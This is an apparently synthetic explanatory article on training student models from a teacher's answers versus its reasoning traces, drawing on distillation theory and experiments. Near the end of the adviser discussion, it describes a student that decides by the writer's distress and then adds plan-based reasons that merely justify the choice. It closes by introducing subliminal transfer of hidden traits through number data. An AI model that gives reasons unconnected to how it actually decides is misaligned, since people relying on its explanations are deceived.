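# Distilling a model's decision policy versus imitating its outputs

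## What a teacher model can give a student to learn from

In machine learning, distillation means training one model, the student, on material produced by another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger, and the usual aim is a student that does nearly the same work at a fraction of the cost. In the narrow sense, the student is trained to match the teacher's full set of output probabilities. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of a course on the later stages of language-model training, says the term is now used more loosely for training a weaker model on whatever a stronger model writes.

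A student can learn to give the teacher's answers without learning how the teacher reaches them. Output imitation trains the student only to reproduce final answers, replies or actions. The teacher's decision policy is the way it gets from a case to a choice, including what it attends to and what it would do in cases nobody has tried. How much of the policy the student learns depends first on what the training data contain.

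### Next tokens and supervised fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

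A student model is asked, "A ticket costs 12 euros and children pay half. How much do two adults and three children pay in total?" The answer is 42. Suppose that "42" is a single token and that the student gives it a probability of 0.25.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that a model gives to a fixed set of example texts. Each example has a prompt *x* and a response made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, and training adjusts the model's parameters, *θ*, to make this quantity small:

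$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. For each token of the response, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave that token. If the student gave "42" a probability of 0.25, the loss for that token is 1.39. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. Lambert explains in *Course Prereqs* that only the response counts towards the loss; the prompt provides context.

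### One problem, four kinds of training example

The least a teacher can supply is its final answer. For a word problem about ticket prices, the training example is the question followed by "42", and the loss has a single term. Anyone who can send questions to a teacher can collect millions of such pairs, but they omit the intermediate steps, such as halving the price of a child's ticket.

A teacher can also supply its probability for each possible answer. In an invented example, it assigns 0.90 to "42", 0.08 to "60" and 0.02 to "30". Forgetting the discount gives 60, and applying it to the adults as well gives 30. The training example holds the question and all three answers with their probabilities, and the loss has a term for each answer, weighted by the teacher's probability. Researchers call these probabilities soft labels, in contrast to the hard label "42".

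The case for soft labels comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which uses a picture of a BMW as an example. A good image classifier assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability for this picture and "carrot" a far smaller one, and the ratio between the two gives a student information about how the teacher generalises. Such probabilities are often too small to affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues divide the teacher's scores by a number, the temperature, before applying the softmax. In the ticket problem, a temperature of 2 turns 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 into about 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, which gives the wrong answers more weight while keeping the order the same.

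"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports an experiment on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller student network trained on the ordinary labels made 146. When the student also had to match the large network's soft labels, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still got only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong, apparently because the soft labels on other digits carried information about what a 3 looks like. After the researchers manually corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of them, but they tuned that correction on the test set itself.

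However, a signal with more information does not always train a better student. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) took networks that had learned to play Atari games and trained students on their play in three ways. One student learned only the teacher's best action at each moment, another learned the teacher's raw values (its estimates of future score for every action), and a third learned a probability distribution made from those values. In Breakout, the best-action student reached 78% of its teacher's score, the raw-value student 34%, and the distribution student 95%. The distribution student did best in all four games they compared, though the gaps were small in Freeway and Pong. The raw-value student did worst in all four, even though raw values contain all the information in the other two signals. Rusu and colleagues suggest this is because the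 choice of action often depends on very small differences in value, and a squared-error loss gives small differences almost no weight.

A teacher can list its probabilities for every possible next token, but not for every possible paragraph, because the number of possible paragraphs grows exponentially with length. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) uses an approximation for machine translation. A trained teacher translates the whole training set, and the student trains on the teacher's highest-scoring translation of each sentence with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. Yet for German to English, the translation the student saw held, on average, only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Most distillation of language models today descends from this method, and is in effect SFT on text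 that a teacher generated.

The same recipe works when the text includes the steps towards an answer. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. For the ticket problem, the training example might now read: "Two adults pay 24. A child pays 6, so three children pay 18. Together that is 42." The loss is the same as before, but with a couple of dozen terms instead of one, and the text now shows the halving. Whether those sentences produced the teacher's answer is a separate question, as is how to train on them.

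In all of these cases, the student copies material the teacher produces. The teacher can instead judge what the student writes. Suppose the student writes, "Two adults pay 24. Three children pay 3 × 12 = 36. Together that is 60." A bare grade of "wrong" doesn't show which step to change. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that such a grade carries the same small amount of information however long the attempt is.

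In on-policy distillation, the teacher gives more detailed feedback by scoring every token in the student's attempt. For each token the student chose, the teacher computes the probability it would have given that token itself. At the "12" in "3 × 12", the student's probability might be 0.6 and the teacher's 0.02, so the penalty is large. At the final "60", the penalty is close to zero because, after 24 and 36, the teacher would also have written 60. Thinking Machines show the same pattern in a real example, a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student was penalized for the phrases that led it to the wrong answer, but not for the answer itself.

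The ranking from least to most information is therefore rough. A bare "wrong" contains less information than a set of soft labels, but judgements on the student's own work are more relevant because they concern mistakes it actually makes.

Access to the teacher often determines what a student can learn from. Soft labels require access to the teacher's probabilities, and Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that token-by-token methods often require teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens. Commercial models used to return reasoning traces with their answers, but Lambert reports that closed services stopped providing them. An outsider who wants to learn from a closed model may have only its final answers.

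### KL divergence

Matching two sets of probabilities calls for a measure of how far apart they are. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions *P* and *Q* over the same options it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The KL divergence KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) is zero when the distributions *P* and *Q* agree and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, which matters for distillation. It is called the forward KL when *P* is the teacher's distribution and the reverse KL when *P* is the student's.

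In the ticket problem, we can suppose there are two sensible ways to begin the solution, with the adults or with the children. The table gives each model's probabilities for these two openings, in that order, and the divergence in both directions, using natural logarithms.

| Teacher | Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

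In the top row, the student almost never uses an opening that the teacher uses half the time. Forward KL gives this a large penalty, which grows without limit as the student's 0.01 shrinks towards zero, while reverse KL levels off at 0.69. In the bottom row, the student puts half its probability on an opening that the teacher almost never uses, and reverse KL gives the larger penalty. Forward KL therefore pushes a student to cover everything the teacher might do, while reverse KL pushes it to avoid what the teacher wouldn't do, even if that means settling on one of several good options.

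Ordinary SFT on a teacher's texts amounts to minimizing forward KL. Lambert shows that the cross-entropy between teacher and student equals the forward KL plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so when the teacher is fixed, minimizing one minimizes the other. Reverse KL arises when the student writes the texts and the teacher scores them.

### Two senses of "policy"

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The *Definitions* appendix of Lambert's *RLHF Book* defines a policy as a "strategy or rule" for deciding which action to take in a given state. For a language model, researchers treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so the policy is the model's probabilities for the next token. Most technical papers on distillation use "policy" in this token-level sense. For agents that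 use tools, the action is larger, such as running a command or editing a file. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, defines an agent's policy as its choice of next action given the task and everything it has done and observed so far.

The decision policy is broader than the token-level policy. In the ticket problem, the student's token-level policy after the question gives a probability for each possible next token, such as "42" or "60". Its decision policy includes whether it halves the price because the question mentions children, and what it would do if the discount applied only to the first two children or if the party included a pensioner.

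The two notions are connected, because a complete list of a model's next-token probabilities for every possible text would determine its behavior. But a student trains only on the texts in its training set, and closely matching the teacher on those doesn't guarantee a match on others. Luo and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents. They write that the record of one successful task is evidence of competence, but "neither competence itself nor automatically reusable knowledge". So when a paper reports that a student has matched its teacher's policy, it is worth checking what "policy" means there and which cases the match covers.

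### From model compression to reasoning traces

In 2006 Bucila and colleagues trained small neural networks to mimic large ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. The small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters and were often just as accurate, according to Ba and Caruana in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014). Ba and Caruana extended this "model compression" to speech recognition. Their network with a single hidden layer had an error rate of 23.1% when trained on human labels, and one of about the same size had an error rate of 21.6% when trained on the scores of a deep ensemble. Hinton and colleagues introduced the name "distillation" and the temperature. Rusu and colleagues applied the method to game-playing agents, where students with a fifteenth of the parameters performed about as well as their teachers, and Kim and Rush applied it to whole sentences.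 In 2023 several groups, including Magister and colleagues and Ho and colleagues, began to train small models on a larger model's chain of thought as well as its answers. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) follows this work up to the present, when teacher models' reasoning is often hidden. One recent method, Trace Inversion, trains a separate model to reconstruct the missing reasoning from the question and the final answer, then trains the student on the reconstruction.

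## Why the same answers can come from different policies

A method like Trace Inversion produces only a guess at the teacher's reasoning, because different lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. In the ticket problem, two adults at 12 euros and three children at 6 euros come to 42 euros. Charging all five the adult price and then taking off a 30% group discount also gives 42 euros. The two calculations give different totals for the next family, one adult and three children, who should pay 30 euros but would pay 33.60 with the group discount.

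Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, put this into a formula. They treat the teacher as going from a case *x* to reasons *r*, and from there to an answer *y*. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all the reasons that could lead to it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(y \mid r, x)\, p(r \mid x)$$

The probability that the teacher gives answer *y* in case *x* is *p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> *p*(*r* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *r*, *x*), where *p*(*r* | *x*) is the probability that the teacher reasons in way *r* about the case, and *p*(*y* | *r*, *x*) is the probability that this reasoning leads to *y*. A student trained on answers learns only about *p*(*y* | *x*), and many different combinations of the other two probabilities add up to the same total. Suppose an adviser tells a certain kind of client to go ahead 90% of the time. The adviser might always study the client's plan, which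 is good, and misjudge it one time in ten. Or the adviser might go by the client's mood 90% of the time, which always leads to "go ahead", and otherwise use a rule that always leads to "stop".

Singh and colleagues describe the loss as *H*(*R* | *X*, *Y*) > 0, which means that someone who knows the case and the answer is still uncertain about the reasons. They conclude that distillation without reasons is "fundamentally information-losing". That is stronger than the formula supports. The formula concerns one case and one answer, but a student trains on thousands, and the answers to varied cases can together resolve uncertainty that remains after a single answer.

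A student that matched the teacher's answers on every possible input would have its entire input-output policy, even if it computed those answers differently. The problem with relying on answers is therefore incomplete coverage. A training set contains far more of some kinds of case than others, and the usual distillation loss averages the mismatch over the training cases, so rare kinds of case hardly affect the loss.

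### An adviser and two rules

Imagine an adviser who answers letters from people about to do something risky, such as leaving a job to open a bakery. The adviser reassures people whose plan is sound and warns the others. A student might instead learn to reassure people who are distressed. These are very different rules, but among these letters they nearly coincide, because the careful planners tend to be worriers and the reckless ones tend to be cheerful. Here are some invented counts for 1,000 letters:

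| | Plan is sound | Plan is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Writer is distressed | 600 | 12 |
| Writer is calm | 8 | 380 |

The two rules agree on 980 of the 1,000 letters, so the wrong rule scores 98%. It would score about the same on a test set drawn from the same source. Then a bank begins sending all its loan applicants to the adviser, and half of them are distressed, whether or not their plans are sound. The two rules now agree only half the time, so the wrong rule scores 50%. If half the plans are sound, half of its mistakes are encouraging someone to go ahead with a bad plan.

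Ruling out the wrong rule with 95% confidence would take 149 answers from the original mailbag. A randomly chosen answer fits that rule with probability 0.98, so *n* of them all fit it with probability 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at *n* = 149.

Of the 1,000 training answers, 20 contradict the wrong rule, so an ideal learner choosing between the two rules would choose the right one. But a real student that follows the wrong rule already scores 98%, so it has little left to gain, and it can fit the other 20 answers by memorizing them. The rule "reassure the distressed, except for these twelve, and also reassure these eight calm people" fits all 1,000 answers but does just as badly as the wrong rule on the bank's applicants.

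If the adviser also gives reasons, and the two rules always lead to different ones ("your savings cover a year's rent" versus "you sound worried"), one example is enough to tell the rules apart. If the reasons are vaguer, and both rules produce the same reasons and the same answer in 70% of cases, it takes nine examples to reduce the chance of seeing no difference to 0.7⁹, or about 4%.

Someone who already suspected the wrong rule could test for it equally well without any reasons, because one letter from a calm person with a sound plan would distinguish it from the right rule. But this requires knowing which wrong rule to test for, and a student could have learned many different ones.

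### CoT information

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, turned this kind of counting into a general theory ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). Take the true rule *h*★, a rival rule *h*, and cases *x* drawn at random from some distribution. The information that separates the two rules is

$$I(h_\star, h) = -\log \Pr_x\left[\,h \text{ and } h_\star \text{ give the same reasons and the same answer on } x\,\right]$$

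*I*(*h*★, *h*) is zero if the two rules always coincide and infinite if they never do. For a set *H* of candidate rules and a tolerated error rate ε, the CoT information, *I*(ε), is the smallest value of *I*(*h*★, *h*) among the rules in *H* that give a wrong answer more than ε of the time. It is therefore determined by the inaccurate rule that is hardest to distinguish from *h*★.

The main bound takes only a few lines to prove. A single example fails to expose a given bad rule with probability at most e^(−*I*(ε)), so *m* independent examples all fail with probability at most e^(−*m·I*(ε)). There are at most |*H*| bad rules. To keep the total chance that any of them survives below δ, it is enough to have

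$$m = \frac{\log |H| + \log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

examples. The standard bound for learning from answers alone is the same, except that it has ε where this one has *I*(ε). Two rules can't agree on both reasons and answer more often than they agree on the answer, and it follows that *I*(ε) is never smaller than ε. The ratio *I*(ε)/ε is roughly the number of bare answers that one example with reasons is worth.

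This applies directly to the adviser. The last column of the table assumes a thousand candidate rules, with every wrong one as hard to catch as the rule about distress. If there is only one wrong rule to catch, the log |*H*| term drops out.

| Training data | Chance that one example fits both rules | Information | Examples needed, one rival | Examples needed, 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
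| Answers only | 0.98 | 0.020 | 149 | 491 |
| Answers with vague reasons | 0.70 | 0.357 | 9 | 28 |
| Answers with reasons that always differ | 0 | infinite | 1 | 1 |

Altabaa and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of examples needed. With fewer than log(1/δ)/*I*(ε) examples, there is a chance of at least δ that some rule with an error of ε or more still fits all the data, whatever learning algorithm is used.

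How much reasons help varies widely with the task. In one simulation, the rules to learn were finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a few internal states, and then accept or reject the string. The "reasons" were the list of states. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that one example with states would be as useful as about 600 without, and the measured gain was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. Most of the benefit came from the early part of the list. In a second simulation, each new bit depended on a weighted sum of the previous eight bits, and the rule ran for 16 steps. The predicted gain was only sixfold, and the measured gain was about fivefold. Both simulations used sets of rules small enough for the program to find every rule that fitted the data and pick one at random, which nobody can do with a neural network.

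At one extreme, reasons unrelated to the answers don't help at all. The theory's main assumption is that some rule in *H* reproduces all of the teacher's answers and reasons exactly, and if that assumption fails, unrelated reasons can even do harm. Altabaa and colleagues describe a student that could reproduce every answer but never the reasons. Training it on the answers alone would work, but if it trains to match both together, every candidate rule fails on every example, and training gives no basis for choosing among them. A small student that has to copy the long traces of a much larger teacher could have a milder version of this problem.

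The bound also applies only to error on the same kind of cases as the training set. If a 2% error rate is acceptable, the rule about distress counts as a success, even though it fails badly on the bank's applicants. Altabaa and colleagues define a separate version of CoT information for when training and test cases differ.

### Longer reasoning

A student that sees only a teacher's answers may need more of them when the teacher's hidden reasoning is longer. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) studied a teacher that applies one fixed next-token rule *T* times and gives the last token as its answer. They showed that the number of examples the student needs can grow in proportion to *T* if it trains on answers alone, but grows at most with the logarithm of *T* if it trains on the whole chain.

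A visible chain of *T* tokens gives the student *T* solved examples of the next-token rule. If the student sees only the last token and every token is 0 or 1, it has to allow for up to 2^*T* possible chains.

In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) compare learning from answers alone to learning mathematics from a master's polished proofs, and learning from the full chain of reasoning to watching the master work, false starts included. They removed the logarithmic dependence on the chain's length, *T*, so when the chain is visible, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on *T* at all, provided the next-token rule comes from a learnable family. With answers alone, the number can grow with *T* at almost any rate, from not at all to proportionally, depending on the family of rules, so long hidden reasoning can take many examples to learn but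 doesn't always.

Joshi, Hanneke and their colleagues grade the student only on its final answer. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which one wrong token anywhere in the chain counts as a failure. This comes closer to measuring whether the student has learned how the teacher reaches its answers.

### When answers suffice but training still fails

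The discussion so far has assumed a learner with unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, a student can have enough answers to determine the rule and still be unable to find it. The standard example is parity, where the answer is whether a string of *d* bits has an odd or even number of ones in a hidden subset of positions. If the hidden positions are the first, fourth and sixth, the string 100101 has three ones there, so the answer is "odd".

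Any two different subsets give the same answer on exactly half of all strings, so each random answer eliminates about half of the wrong subsets that remain. Answers were much less informative in the adviser example, where the rival rule agreed 98% of the time. With 100 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, and by the bound above, 105 random answers are enough to identify the right one with 95% confidence. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, can also find it quickly. Kim and Suzuki (2024) point out in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that, for strings of *d* bits, this method needs a number of examples proportional to *d* and a number of steps proportional to *d*³.

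Neural networks learn differently, by gradient descent: they make many small adjustments, each in the direction that most reduces the loss. On parity there is almost no such direction. A guess with 49 of 50 hidden positions right scores 50%, the same as a guess with none right, so getting closer to the right subset doesn't improve the score. Kim and Suzuki prove that a gradient-based learner working from answers can't find a randomly chosen subset within a certain polynomial number of steps. An earlier version of the theorem covers gradients averaged over all possible strings, so even unlimited answers wouldn't help. So although a student that matched the teacher everywhere would have the teacher's policy, training may never produce such a student.

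The theorem assumes small errors in the gradients, chosen in the least helpful way, and a learner that uses only averages and never compares examples. Kim and Suzuki cite a proof that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent can solve parity in polynomial time, so the theorem doesn't cover all neural networks. But the difficulty seems to be real in practice. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) says that parity is believed to be hard for gradient-based neural learners to learn from answers alone, and cites experiments that agree. If some of the answers are wrong, Gaussian elimination fails too, and researchers believe that no efficient algorithm exists.

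Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, learns parity with a polynomial number of updates when its training examples include intermediate steps. They divided the hidden positions into pairs, and the examples gave the parity of each pair, then of each group of four, and so on up to the whole subset. Each step therefore depends on only two earlier results.

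After training, the student has to rely on its own intermediate results, so an early mistake could spoil everything after it. Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate is at most the sum of the individual steps' error rates, measured when each step receives correct inputs.

Their result extends beyond parity to any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Such a function becomes learnable if the training examples show enough of the steps. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned in polynomial time from the answers alone.

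Transformers are the design behind today's language models. Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct result of every intermediate step. Their setup made the task considerably easier, though, because part of the model already computed the parity of two bits, and training only had to find which bits to combine.

Joshi and colleagues found the same split in another setting, in which each new bit depends on whether a weighted sum of the last *d* bits passes a threshold. Seeing the steps may not greatly reduce the number of examples needed there. The bounds are about *d*² for answers alone and *d* log *T* with the steps when the chains aren't too long, but they don't know whether the gap is real. The steps do greatly reduce the computation needed, because they make finding the weights a linear programming problem,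 which computers solve easily. No polynomial-time algorithm can learn the rule from answers alone, assuming that certain shallow circuits are hard to learn. That assumption follows from common cryptographic ones, such as the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption. Joshi and colleagues call this computational gap "perhaps the biggest advantage of Chain-of-Thought training".

The two kinds of loss need different remedies. A student learning from the adviser could do without reasons if someone chose its cases better, but a student learning parity needs to be shown the steps. It is hard to know how often a language model faces a problem like parity, because the proofs concern networks trained from scratch, and a student pretrained on much of the internet can do many of the steps before distillation begins.

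### When the training cases can't separate the rules

In the adviser example, at least 2% of the letters distinguished the two rules. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, ran an experiment in which the rewards did not distinguish the possible rules at all. They used reinforcement learning to train agents in a simulated room with four objects, rewarding them for choosing the odd one out. During training, the right object was always unique in color, shape and texture, so an agent could go by any of the three and collect every reward. In the terms used above, the chance that an example fits two of these rules is 1, so the examples give zero information about which one to learn, and no amount of further training on these rewards would settle it.

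The test separated the features, so that one object had a unique color, another a unique shape, a third a unique texture, and the fourth nothing unique. Agents trained on rewards alone tended to choose by color, which was the easiest feature to learn. Other agents had also learned to predict a short explanation that mentioned just one of the features. These agents chose by the feature in their explanations more than 85% of the time, whether it was color, shape or texture. The explanations had no effect on the rewards, and the agents received no explanations during the test.

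This result is stronger than the theory strictly implies. An agent could have predicted sentences about shape perfectly while still choosing by color, since the only link between the two outputs in training was that the same network produced them. Lampinen and colleagues think that predicting the explanations changed how the agents represented the objects, and that this changed their choices. The agents did not always choose by the explained feature, and each condition had only three training runs.

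The content of the explanations also mattered in related odd-one-out tasks. Explanations picked at random from other rooms gave no benefit, and those that responded to what the agent had just done helped most. Giving the agent explanations as input, instead of having it predict them, didn't help.

Another way to break such a tie is to create new cases. In a further experiment, Lampinen and colleagues gave the agents a "magic wand" that could change an object's color, shape or texture. The agents had three trials to work out which feature earned the reward, then a fourth trial with a larger reward for getting it right. Rewards alone could in principle have taught the agents to experiment, but only those that also trained on explanations learned to do so.

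In the first experiment, all three explanations were true of every correct object. They differed only in which feature the researchers wanted the agent to use. Explanations can therefore pass on a policy that the rewards leave open, but the student will learn whichever policy they describe. That is the teacher's own policy only if the teacher acts on the reasons it states. If the adviser goes by distress and then writes a paragraph about the plan, a student that relies on the paragraph will learn a different rule from the one the adviser uses. A student can also do the same as this adviser, choosing its reply by the writer's distress and then adding remarks about the plan that justify it. Its reasons and answers could then match those of an honest adviser in 98% of cases, and ruling out such a student would again take 149 examples.

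## What a student trained only on answers learns and misses

In early 2023, several groups tried to copy ChatGPT by fine-tuning small open models on its replies. The developers of one copy, Vicuna, estimated that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested how much of ChatGPT's ability these students had acquired. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

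About 70 crowdworkers compared replies to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written which, and they rated the best student's reply as equal to or better than ChatGPT's about 70% of the time. But on standard tests of factual questions, general knowledge, coding and grade-school math, the students did no better than the base model they started from, and sometimes worse. Training on more conversations didn't raise their scores.

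The students had learned ChatGPT's style. The table compares a base model, the student at two stages, and a second ChatGPT reply to the same prompt. The last column is a rough ceiling, since ChatGPT doesn't write the same reply twice.

| Match with ChatGPT's reply | Base model | Student, 20M tokens | Student, 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
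| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone (no comparison; GPT-4 judged) | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the student matched the structure of ChatGPT's answer, with an overview, a numbered list of differences and a closing summary, but got the content wrong.

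Gudibande and colleagues think a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, which used about a thousand times more data than they had for imitation. They also repeat other researchers' worry that copying a model with more knowledge may teach a student to guess. A teacher that has learned a fact might have a policy of recalling it and then stating it, but a student that hasn't learned the fact can copy only the second step.

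Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better, which is another example of the coverage problem. On a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter base model answered 20% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT answered 31%. Training on the broad mix of conversations lowered the student's score to 15%, but training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples that resembled the test raised it to 27%.

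Later work overturned part of this pessimism by showing that a modest amount of imitation data can add a hard skill. In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) trained students on datasets of up to about 100 million tokens, less data than Gudibande and colleagues used. Their students with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. But these students started from much stronger base models and also learned from long reasoning traces, so a controlled comparison is needed to separate the two effects.

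### The same student with and without reasoning

In *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-235B, a model whose written reasoning can be turned on or off, as the teacher. They collected 1.6 million pairs of replies, each pair answering the same question once with reasoning and once without. They then trained students of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on either the replies with reasoning or those without.

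The benefit of training with reasoning depended on the task. On open-ended questions, and on math in any format, a 3-billion-parameter student trained with reasoning matched or nearly matched a 14-billion-parameter student trained without it. On general multiple-choice questions the gains were smaller and less consistent, and for students under 1.5 billion parameters, training on plain replies worked about as well.

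A student that reasons also uses more computation than one that gives plain replies, about 7 times as much on an open-ended question and 10 to 15 times as much on a general multiple-choice one. In *Scale or Reason?*, a revision of the same paper with 18 benchmarks, Boizard and colleagues compared students at equal computation. In most configurations, plain replies gave the best or nearly the best accuracy for the computation used. Reasoning did as well only on open-ended tasks with students of at least 7 billion parameters. Someone with a fixed budget may therefore do better to train a larger student on plain replies.

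However, the plain replies often included some working. For one problem about a limit, the teacher wrote 1,417 characters with its reasoning switched off and 11,225 with it on, and the shorter reply still worked through the algebra. In math, then, the experiment compares short working with long working, so it probably understates what a student loses when it is trained on answers with no working at all.

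In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) trained some students on a teacher's reasoning traces and answers, and others on the answers alone. Their main teacher, Qwen3.5-397B, answered questions in math, science, medicine and common sense, and they kept about 283,000 traces that led to correct answers. The table shows the students' accuracy after training with LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

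| Test questions | Qwen 0.8B: answers / traces | Llama 8B: answers / traces | Qwen 9B: answers / traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 7.5% / 59.6% | 13.1% / 45.8% | 31.9% / 94.3% |
| Science | 64.5% / 72.5% | 70.3% / 80.1% | 91.1% / 94.5% |
| Medicine | 36.8% / 40.5% | 53.3% / 60.0% | 65.3% / 75.5% |
| Common sense | 55.9% / 59.9% | 67.2% / 72.2% | 79.8% / 84.8% |
| Reasoning benchmarks not used in training | 44.3% / 54.7% | 51.4% / 56.5% | 76.5% / 92.2% |

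Without traces, all three students did very badly at math, but they lost only about 3 to 10 points in science, medicine and common sense. The last row covers unfamiliar benchmarks. For the two Qwen students, the gap there was more than twice as large as on the common-sense questions, as one would expect if answers alone taught them something narrower. But for the Llama student, the two gaps were about the same.

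The math scores depend on how long the students' replies were as well as on what the students learned. The two smaller students trained on answers replied in two to four tokens on average, too few to work through a problem at test time. A student might know how to solve a problem and still fail because training had taught it to reply at once.

With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, answer-only training became unstable. The 0.8B student scored 0.1% overall because on nearly every question it kept writing until it hit the 8,192-token limit. The 9B student also hit the limit almost every time and scored 55%, while the Llama student gave two-token replies and scored 18%. These failures reflect the training setup more than what answers can teach. Griot and colleagues suggest that base models may need a different setup to learn to answer directly. The training loss did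 not reveal the problem, since the 9B student's final loss was 0.289 on answers, lower than the 0.314 on full traces.

Training on short traces recovers most of what a student misses when it is trained only on answers. Griot and colleagues had another model summarize each trace in less than a tenth of its length, about 600 characters on average. The 9B student trained with LoRA on these summaries scored 88.9% in math, compared with 61.2% when it was trained on the original traces cut off at the same length. The number of training tokens was the same, so the difference came from which steps the student saw.

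Chen and colleagues tested which parts of a training example a student learns most from. Each example had a question, a reasoning trace and an answer section. The student always read the whole example, but the loss counted only the parts the researchers chose. Counting only the answer section gave the lowest accuracy on AIME, and adding the question helped a little. Every combination that included the trace did much better, and also counting the question or answer made little difference.

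The answer sections in this experiment typically summarized the solution, and in the largest dataset they averaged 469 tokens. Learning to write them taught the student little about solving new problems, probably because it could always read the finished trace and only had to summarize it. The result is therefore weaker evidence about students that never see a trace.

Students also learned more from the early part of an example than from the late part. Those trained on only the first half of each example reached about 91% of the accuracy of students trained on the full text, while those trained on only the second half did far worse. On average, the correct answer first appeared between 41% and 56% of the way through, and much of the text after it was checking and restating.

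### Where answers are enough

Reasoning helps little on general multiple-choice questions, which makes sense if the teacher needs only a step or two to answer them. Joshi and colleagues showed that the number of answers a student needs to learn from can grow with the number of hidden steps behind each one, so with few steps the student misses little. One question in Boizard and colleagues' training data asks what isolators in microwave antennas are made of, and comes with a passage that gives ferrite as the example. The teacher's trace adds almost nothing to the answer, since it goes over the passage and includes a doubt and a second check before concluding that the material is ferrite.

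A pretrained student may also have learned the relevant facts already. It then mainly learns from the answers which facts to use and how to format its reply, and short answers are enough for that.

Having few possible answers doesn't make a task easy to learn from answers alone. Parity has only two, yet gradient descent struggles with it. Boizard and colleagues also found clear gains from reasoning on multiple-choice math. The results of Griot and colleagues are less useful for separating the effects of subject and format, because their science questions were all multiple-choice while about 85% of their math questions asked for a number.

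Some tasks that seem to call for deliberation also train well from answers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) studies models that compare research ideas and predict which will do better. On one independently built test set, a Qwen3 model trained directly on the answers scored 63.4%. Four versions trained to reason first scored between 56.5% and 67.5%, depending on the method, and two of them did worse than the direct version. The experiment tested training on answers in general more than copying a teacher, but it shows that adding reasoning doesn't always help.

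Even a high score doesn't rule out a shortcut like the rule about distress, which also scored 98%.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Answers can also pass on traits that nobody can see in them. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this effect and named it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In their best-known experiment, they told a teacher in its system prompt, a standing instruction, that it loved owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. An example request in *Subliminal Steering* (2026) begins "The sequence starts with: 998, 799, 388."

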